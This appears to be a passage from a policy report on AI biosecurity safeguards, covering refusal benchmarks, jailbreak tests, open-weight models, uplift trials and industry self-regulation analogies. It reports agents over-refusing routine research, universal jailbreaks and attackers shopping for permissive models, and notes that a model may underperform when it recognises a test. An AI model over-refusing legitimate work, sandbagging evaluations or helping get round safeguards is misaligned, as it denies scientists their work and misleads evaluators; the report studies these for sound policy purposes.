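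As Gemini improved by 28 points, a filter outside the model went from producing none of its refusals in the first run to almost all of them in July. Its answers to harmless prompts barely changed. A developer can evidently close much of the gap in weeks, with little effect on ordinary users. But GPT-5.5 fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20 by 12 over the same period, so a certificate based on a test at release could soon be out of date.

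The models also shared a weakness. One topic, which the researchers do not name, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A shared test revealed that developers had neglected the same danger even without a common standard, which critics worry could cause such neglect.

BioTIER measures whether a model provides information, but not whether the information is correct or would help anyone build a weapon. GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses few dangerous prompts, but it also has much less knowledge than current models. The prompts are single questions, and the scores don't measure how models respond in long conversations, in other languages or to jailbreaks.

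### Tests of agents and of jailbreaks

Companies' safeguards did worse at letting legitimate research through in a test with agents. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, an account of the results by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that agents asked to do the work directly refused legitimate research more often than the disguised threats. GPT-5.5's external filter alone blocked 40% of the routine tasks, although the model answered nearly every harmless BioTIER question.

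The two results are compatible because a filter can recognise a plain question about vaccines as harmless and still block work on a file full of viral sequences. A company could therefore pass a standard based only on questions and answers while obstructing the scientists who use agents most. The blocking may be avoidable. LatchBio found no wrongful refusals in its tests of Grok 4.6, which detected malicious intent through the model's own behaviour and relied less on separate filters than its rivals did. These tests come from a single company and need to be repeated by others.

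Governments have tested whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In September 2025, NIST's AI centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models. That test was not specific to biology. Both findings suggest that the gap between developers remains, and may widen, when users try to get around the safeguards.

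### Whether attackers go to the weakest developer

Critics of company-set safeguards argue that an attacker needs only one permissive model, so the developer with the weakest safeguards determines the risk for everyone. This resembles Anthropic's collective-action argument.

Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers together have 95% of users and each lets 1% of dangerous requests through. A fifth has the other 5% of users and lets 40% through. If every attacker uses the fifth developer's product, 40% of their requests succeed. If attackers use whichever product they already have, about 3% succeed (95% of 1% plus 5% of 40%).

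| Change | Attackers use the product they have | Attackers seek out the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 40% |
| The four large developers halve their failures | 2.5% | 40% |
| The fifth developer halves its failures | 2.0% | 20% |

The fifth developer matters a great deal whether or not attackers seek it out. If none do, its small group of users still accounts for about two-thirds of the successful requests. If one in ten attackers seeks out its product because it is the weakest, while the rest stay where they are, the overall success rate rises from 3% to almost 7%.

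Marshall and colleagues tested how well such "model shopping" would work. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker with access to one permissive model would therefore gain little from consulting others. About 60% of the prompts got an answer from at least one of the four leading closed models in the July test. Claude Opus 4.8 gave none of those answers, but a user it refused could still try the other three.

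There is much less evidence about what attackers do than about the opportunities open to them. The five cases of possible weapons-related research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved people using Claude, the strictest family of models in the BioTIER results, so they apparently hadn't chosen the most permissive product available. But Anthropic can only find misuse on its own service, so its figures would not include anyone who started with a more permissive model or moved to one after a refusal.

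The assumption of model shopping probably fits a serious attacker better. Developers expect that someone planning a biological weapon would persist for weeks or months, and trying another chatbot takes minutes. A cautious attacker also has reason to avoid companies that monitor accounts and may call the police. The assumption of habit better fits someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse, or whose legitimate research gradually becomes dangerous.

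The risk depends on the most permissive model that can provide real help, which may not be the model with the lowest refusal score. If the fifth developer's model makes serious mistakes that a beginner can't spot, its 40% figure overstates the danger, and a very capable model that lets through 5% could be worse. A standard should therefore focus on the weakest safeguards among models above the capability threshold and exempt old or less capable models.

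### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this argument because they can be both permissive and fairly capable. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science blog, that gap is 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The blog adds that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up, so the true lag may be longer. A model can also catch up in general ability and still be behind in biology.

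Even so, the lag is short compared with the time since companies activated their biological safeguards. If open models had been eight months behind, twice Epoch's estimate, they would have reached the general level of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, by January 2026. Someone seeking that level of help with a known weapon may therefore have had an alternative to the protected models for most of 2026. This does not prove that dangerous open models exist, because Anthropic never established that Opus 4 was dangerous. But a company's safeguards cannot by themselves keep an ability out of reach once open models have it too.

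Few safeguards survive the release of a model's weights:

| Safeguard | After anyone can download the model |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Remains, but further training may restore some of what developers removed |
| Refusal training | Remains until somebody retrains the model |
| Classifiers | Depend on whoever runs the model |
| Trusted access and account monitoring | Depend on whoever runs the model |
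| Protection of the weights | No longer applies |

The BioTIER table shows how open models scored before anyone tampered with them. Even then, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, which is lower than either score for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5.

Filtering looks like the most promising safeguard for an open model, since it aims to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge that retraining could bring out. Developers of biological models already use it. Evo 2's developers, for instance, removed dangerous pathogens from the DNA sequences they trained it on. But *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes research by Scale AI, several universities and non-profits that casts doubt on how much such filtering achieves once users can download and modify the model. Filtering can make misuse harder,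 but a developer could not rely on it as the only barrier.

Companies that host open models could add their own classifiers. This might cover many users, because the largest open models are too big for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, have 685 billion parameters. But hosts would currently have trouble finding good classifiers. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested freely available ones on 33 disguised threats and 40 routine research tasks. The classifiers did not flag the threats effectively, blocked legitimate work, and often gave the wrong reasons. A well-funded team could also avoid a host's classifiers by renting or buying the hardware and running the model itself.

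SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. At the lower threshold, this is largely right about determined attackers. A standard that left out open models would inconvenience them and stop some careless or impulsive people, but anyone willing to look could still get the help from an open model.

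### What a delay is worth

The usual reply is that safeguards on closed models still give defenders time. Suppose defenders need twelve months to prepare for a new ability after they discover it. If closed models gave everybody that ability on release, attackers would have twelve months to exploit it. If safeguards kept it from attackers until an open model caught up four months later, they would have eight months. If defenders needed only three months to prepare, the same four-month delay would leave attackers no time to exploit the ability before defences were ready.

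GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how safeguards can give defenders time before open models catch up. Before OpenAI released the model to selected organisations in June 2026, SecureBio examined a version without safeguards. That version reliably found a known way past one commercial program for screening DNA orders, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task. If open models took four months to match GPT-5.6 Sol's general ability, they would do so in late October, giving the makers of screening software time to test and repair their programs. The Microsoft-led group's earlier repair of screening software shows that a coordinated repair is possible. Vaccines usually take longer to develop, so the same delay would help less with defences that depend on them.

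The delay is more valuable at the upper threshold. If only the newest closed models can replace a world-leading specialist, safeguards on a handful of products can keep that ability from most attackers until open models match it. The delay helps only if someone uses the time. The safeguards must also withstand well-funded teams, and the models' weights must stay secret, because a stolen model would end the delay at once.

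Strict safeguards on closed models may drive some attackers to open models, where no company can see their questions. This weakens the case for a standard that covers only closed models, but not by much, because answering dangerous requests in order to monitor the people who make them would give those people real help in exchange for uncertain information.

A standard could cover open models by requiring the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer. A developer about to publish a model's weights could not base that argument on classifiers or account checks, because users can remove them. It would have to remove the refusal training, test the model, and show that its remaining capabilities were below the threshold.

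Such a rule would effectively ban releasing the weights of any model above the threshold. This would considerably hinder researchers, who use open models to study how AI works and to analyse data they cannot send to an outside company. The ban would be hard to justify at the lower threshold, which nobody can measure well, and easier to justify at the upper one, where the possible harm is far greater and a release cannot be undone. Several of the open models in the BioTIER tests, including DeepSeek's and GLM, come from Chinese companies, so an American or European rule would leave much of the problem in place unless China adopted a similar one.

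## Whether biological danger can be measured well enough for a common standard

A rule that applies only above a capability threshold needs a test that shows which models are above it, and the companies do not have one. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether a model has passed even the lower biological threshold, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with triggers that would work the same way for every developer. They proposed one for hacking, but for biology they could only describe the evidence a trigger would need.

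### Multiplying the stages of an attack

They estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm from a success. For biology, they concentrate on P because AI affects it most directly, and they put no figures on the other two.

An attacker must pass a series of stages, from the first idea to avoiding detection. P is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. Some stages mainly require information, which is what AI has helped with most so far, while others require materials, equipment or hands-on skill.

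Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.4 chance of passing the planning stage of an attack and a 0.1 chance of passing each of its three practical stages.

| Help from a model | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Planning rises to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250 |
| One practical stage rises to 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0016, or 1 in 625 |
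| Every stage improves by a factor of 1.4 | 0.56 × 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 | about 0.0015, or 1 in 650 |

Perfect help with planning could multiply the attacker's chances by at most 2.5, since no probability can exceed 1, while help with any one practical stage could multiply them by up to 10. Modest help at every stage raises the attacker's chances about as much as a great deal of help at one practical stage, but a test of any single stage would miss most of that increase.

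A trigger that fired when a model doubled the chance of success would fire if the chance of success at planning rose to 0.8, although 1,249 in 1,250 attempts would still fail. If the three practical stages each had a 0.5 chance of success, the same help with planning would raise the total from 5% to 10%. The chance would again double, but the increase would be 125 times as large. A ratio is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the starting chance is known, and nobody knows it for biological weapons. Even a small increase may be intolerable. If a successful attack killed a million people, raising the chance of success by 0.0004 would add 400 expected deaths per attempt.

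The calculation can also make the practical stages look safer than they are. An attacker may have several ways through a stage and needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of passing the stage is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate that chance by almost half. Anterola and colleagues treat the protection from these stages as temporary, because biological design tools and automated laboratories may be turning some practical obstacles into problems of information.

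### Why hacking has a trigger and biology does not

Evaluators can let a model attempt a complete cyberattack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues chose a simulation in which the attack takes 32 steps. They propose that every developer should have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes all 32 in at least some attempts, with a fixed computing budget and the same supporting software. No earlier model had done so, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the proposed rule would have covered both. OpenAI classified its model as "High" and added safeguards under its own framework. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the more capable model triggered no requirements under it, although the company chose to restrict access anyway.

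Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent a fluke from setting off the trigger. But under the statistical method they specify, a single success meets this requirement, however many attempts fail. Success in a simulation also differs from success against a real company with alert defenders. Even so, different evaluators can run the same test and check their estimates against records of real cyberattacks.

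Steph Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Sophisticated biological attacks are also too rare to provide a record for correcting wrong estimates. Researchers therefore have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to complete each stage of an attack.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that could do the job of the network simulation. It would have to be unsaturated, meaning that models still have room to improve on it, accepted across companies, and informative about the whole chain. None of the candidates met all three requirements:

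| Test | Unsaturated? | Accepted across companies? | Covers the whole chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory troubleshooting | Yes; the best models score about 52% and experts about 22% | Yes | No |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | Barely | Yes | No |
| Modelling the functions of biological sequences | Yes | No, only Anthropic uses it | No |
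| Anthropic's trials with human participants | Does not apply | No, and outsiders cannot repeat them | Nearly |

A benchmark can also stop being reassuring long before models reach the maximum score. Luca Righetti, who helped run a large laboratory trial of AI assistance, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts. OpenAI's o3 then outperformed 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which they answered troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The test can still rank models, but a score above the experts' neither rules out danger nor proves it, because the test covers only some of the steps needed to cause biological harm.

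Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological trigger. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with uncertainty ranges, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The trigger would fire if more than one scenario in ten showed a large enough increase in the chance of success, for example a doubling, provided that the help came at the hard practical stages. Nobody has collected these estimates yet. The trigger would also fire more easily when experts were less certain, because more scenarios would fall at the extremes. This could give developers that want to avoid the trigger a useful incentive to pay for better evidence.

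### What trials with people have found

An uplift trial gives the same task to people with and without access to a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such public trial in a working laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' practical experience with the relevant techniques. They resemble the people with basic technical training described in the companies' lower threshold.

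A statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group that had access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using any dangerous pathogen. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

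Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. A larger share of the AI group also succeeded at each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

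That range includes both a slight disadvantage from using AI and more than a doubling of success. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true figure is above two. A trigger that fired when that chance reached one in ten could therefore fire on a trial whose main finding was that AI made no significant difference.

Few people in either group completed the core tasks, which limits what the trial can establish. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Many may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated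 YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models.

The Frontier Model Forum announced in its undated *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues have now published, since the designs match and they name both organisations among their funders. AI companies therefore indirectly paid for some of the most reassuring evidence about their products. Each of the two organisations also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered their main analysis in advance and published their code, and the funders had no authority over the design.

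People working at a computer gained much more from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI.

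AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, making them around three and a half times as likely to be right. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

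On one virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper, and AI gave no advantage: participants without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for information, which AI would otherwise have helped with, although they also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this task. They could not rule out that some participants in the group without AI had secretly used it.

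They also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. A lack of complaints is weak evidence for that conclusion. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stronger biological protections.

Anterola and colleagues say Anthropic's in-house trials come closest to covering the whole chain. Compared with participants who had no model, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, both below the mark of two that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 because it made more critical errors. The samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so the rise towards two and the later fall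 may both be due to chance. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

### Why two results may not be comparable

The figures from these trials look as if they belong on one scale, but each compares something different:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.42 | The chance of completing a laboratory task |
| 4.16 | The odds of a correct result at a computer |
| 1.82 and 1.97 | Scores on laboratory protocols |
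| 2.53 | Scores on a plan for acquiring a weapon |

Anthropic measured 1.82-fold uplift on one task and 2.53-fold uplift on another with Claude Opus 4. If a common standard required stronger safeguards at twofold uplift, the model would need them based on the second task but not the first.

The comparison group matters as much as the task. Suppose people with a model score 30 points in each of two trials, while people without it score 10 in the first and 20 in the second, perhaps because the second group is better at searching the internet. The uplift, measured as the ratio of the scores, is 3 in the first trial and 1.5 in the second, even though people with the model scored the same in both.

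NTI and Concordia AI have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to work on such problems. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes the system under test from the procedure for testing it. The system includes the model and its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring, the comparison group and how hard testers try to get the model's best performance. A change in any of these can alter the result even when the model stays the same. For example, one evaluator might set a model's reasoning effort to "high" and another to "max", and evaluators do not always report the setting.

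Fuller reports would reveal such differences but could not establish that two tests measure the same ability. One virology test may measure recall while another measures the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Before treating two tests as equivalent, evaluators would have to run both on the same systems and check whether the results agree. NTI notes that a low score helps rule out a dangerous ability only if the test could have detected that ability and the testers elicited the model's best performance.

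The working group plans a shared template for reports and an exercise in which participants each decide how they would respond to the same finding. The exercise could show whether developers disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept, which is hard to tell from their current frameworks. But the group will discuss only public information and will not certify tests, so it cannot check the private evaluations behind many of the companies' decisions.

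### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support the popular alarm about AI and biorisk. One early study had suggested that chatbots could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the claim.

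Sceptics mainly argue that information is only an early step towards an attack, because an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and skills that take years to acquire. Specialised biological tools also had serious weaknesses, as their predictions often failed outside simulations. Peppin and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study every step towards an attack, and policymakers to concentrate on models built for biology instead of every general-purpose model. Some of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which would have to pay for stricter rules, but most came from universities and research institutes.

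Their reading of the trials is much less convincing now. A study with 45 people can easily miss a real effect, and Zhang and colleagues have since found a large one on computer-based tasks. Their argument about the chain has held up better, because Hong and colleagues used far stronger models and still found little improvement in finished laboratory work.

That result surprised many specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) had collected predictions of it from 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The median virologist expected 40%. These errors weaken the case for a biological trigger based on expert estimates, although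 the groups were too small to show that virologists predict worse than others.

After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That fivefold uplift would raise the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%, since an attacker would still face other obstacles. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's answers, which might reflect learning, conformity or both.

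The sceptics' argument is much less reassuring about experts. A well-funded team with a laboratory and trained staff is more likely to succeed at the practical stages, so the same help with information adds more to its overall chance of success. In the invented example, doubling the chance at the planning stage added 125 times as much to the overall chance when each practical stage had a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Novices' failures in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence about the upper threshold. Trials with experts would be more relevant, but Righetti expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work could be dangerous.

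### Acting before proof

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists disagree about how much risk AI poses in biology, but that they and policymakers are unprepared for it, The Irish Times reports. Both can be true, because preparation takes time and the evidence comes late.

The laboratory trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models during it. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so results from any similar trial will arrive after customers have started using the model. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quick benchmarks still predict what people can do. He thinks the money is easier to find than the staff, since the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, a leading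 biology benchmark that he says cost $2.9 million.

He also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to build. If a trial took nine months and a classifier another six, a company that waited for the result would leave a dangerous model unprotected for fifteen months. Starting earlier would also give the company time to stop its classifier from blocking harmless research.

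Unnecessary safeguards can block legitimate work, as when biologists could not use Claude Fable 5 for routine questions. But a company can loosen a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did, while nobody can undo an attack. Righetti's plan also depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards if a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than they thought. They cannot do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing before release is much stronger for open-weight models.

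Requiring developers to act unless they can rule out danger would still make a poor common standard on its own. No developer can rule out danger for a strong model with present tests, so the rule would apply to every strong model and might never stop applying. A better rule would specify in advance which evidence triggers the duty and which evidence ends it. For example, every model that matched experts on a shared virology benchmark might need basic safeguards, unless its developer showed in a sufficiently large trial that it gave little help with practical work. Such a rule would cover some harmless models, which would be acceptable at the lower threshold, where Anthropic has found its protections affordable. It would be harder to justify at the upper threshold, where the recommended security is much more expensive.

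### Measuring safeguards instead of danger

A standard for safeguards can avoid some of these difficulties. Evaluators can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or how long a skilled team takes to find a jailbreak, without knowing how likely an attack is. In its taxonomy of biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum separates these safeguard evaluations from tests of knowledge, reasoning and automation, which developers mostly run before adding safeguards.

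Safeguard tests are also quicker and more precise. An evaluator can put hundreds of prompts to a model without a laboratory and repeat the test after every update. If a model refused 95% of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, the sampling error would be about two percentage points either way. The laboratory trial involved 153 people over eight weeks, but the uncertainty range for the ratio between the two groups' success rates on the core tasks still ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

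A precise result from a safeguard test can still mislead if real attackers ask different questions or know better jailbreaks. It also applies only to the version tested and does not measure what a thief could do with stolen weights. Safeguard tests cannot entirely replace capability tests, because someone still has to decide which models need protection and how much.

Anterola and colleagues' formula includes a factor for how a developer releases its model, which connects the two kinds of measurement. For the strongest hacking models, they calculated that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access to keep expected damage below $1 billion a year. They stress that this figure rests on their own guesses and is a target for auditors, not evidence that any company has met it.

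To replace the guesses, auditors would have to measure how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse, how often jailbreaks work, how easily outsiders take over accounts and how well the company protects its weights. Developers could measure these for their biological safeguards using the same methods, without laboratory work and before anyone agrees on how dangerous the models are.

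## What other industries show about voluntary and binding standards

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, biologists and payment-card companies have developed shared safety standards. Penalties for breaking them range from embarrassment to prison. The best evidence on whether such standards work comes from the chemical industry, where researchers could compare companies that took part with those that did not.

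### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that one badly run plant could destroy public confidence in all of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article whose author advises INPO. Claims Journal (2010) reports that a presidential panel had recommended the institute, but no law required the companies to create or join it.

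INPO inspects each plant with teams that include inspectors on loan from other operators, then gives the plant a confidential numerical grade. James Ellis, a former INPO chief executive, lists these grades among the reasons the system works, along with tough language, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry and an effect on insurance rates. Every year the chief executives see their companies ranked from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Criticism from people who run reactors is harder for an executive to dismiss than the same criticism from an official who has never run one.

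Insurance gives INPO's inspections financial consequences. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes close links between INPO and the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it insures. The blogger Jack Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insured. He adds that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect makes the operators insure one another.

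INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The paper reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC followed up with an inspection and ordered a shutdown.

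Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on INPO, describes its success as surprising, and most later writers agree. But nobody can measure INPO's effect properly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Regulation also became stricter after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to tougher enforcement and to protesters who had learned to diagnose faults in particular plants. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

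The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Utilities run a few similar types of reactor for decades, so a lesson from one plant still applies at another years later, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so they lost little by sharing a better procedure. According to the Los Angeles Times article, few AI companies are likely to lend out key employees who know their secrets, so it suggests that a review body hire its own engineers. INPO also works mainly to prevent accidents, whereas a safeguard against biological misuse has to withstand people trying to defeat it.

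### Chemicals

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

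The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. One code required members to keep reducing their waste but let each company decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel persistent offenders but had not done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have much in common with these codes, since they also describe procedures and let each company set its own targets and judge its own results.

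King and Lenox tested the programme using a federal database of the toxic emissions that factories must report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and products. Companies with worse records than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could truthfully report large reductions while non-members were doing at least as well.

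Companies that find pollution hard to reduce may be the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether it had belonged to the association before the programme existed. In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average effect on pollution per employee, and the most favourable end of their 95% range was a reduction of only 2%. In the final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, they found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so a 15.9% increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The estimate changed so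 much between versions that its exact size is unreliable, but neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

The same researchers found that membership did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

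The larger figure depends on a bold assumption about what would have happened without the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, reports 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The researchers' model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. Some difference is plausible, because members tended to run larger plants in more polluting parts of the industry. But the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

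Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate. They think the programme did better on accidents than on pollution because preventing accidents was already in the companies' interest. Executives can improve safety at fairly low cost by giving it more attention, and the company then saves on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment and may bring no profit. If AI developers behave the same way, they will voluntarily adopt safeguards they can afford, as Anthropic did at the lower threshold, but will need outside pressure to build very expensive ones, such as those protecting model weights against hostile states.

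Critics of Responsible Care wanted outside inspection. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified problems of collective action in the programme. In 2002 an official of the association told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and from 2005 members had to be certified by an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

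A likely reason is that a plant can pass an audit of its management system while polluting as much as before. The annual AI audits required in Illinois could have the same weakness, because auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025)). Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the programme.

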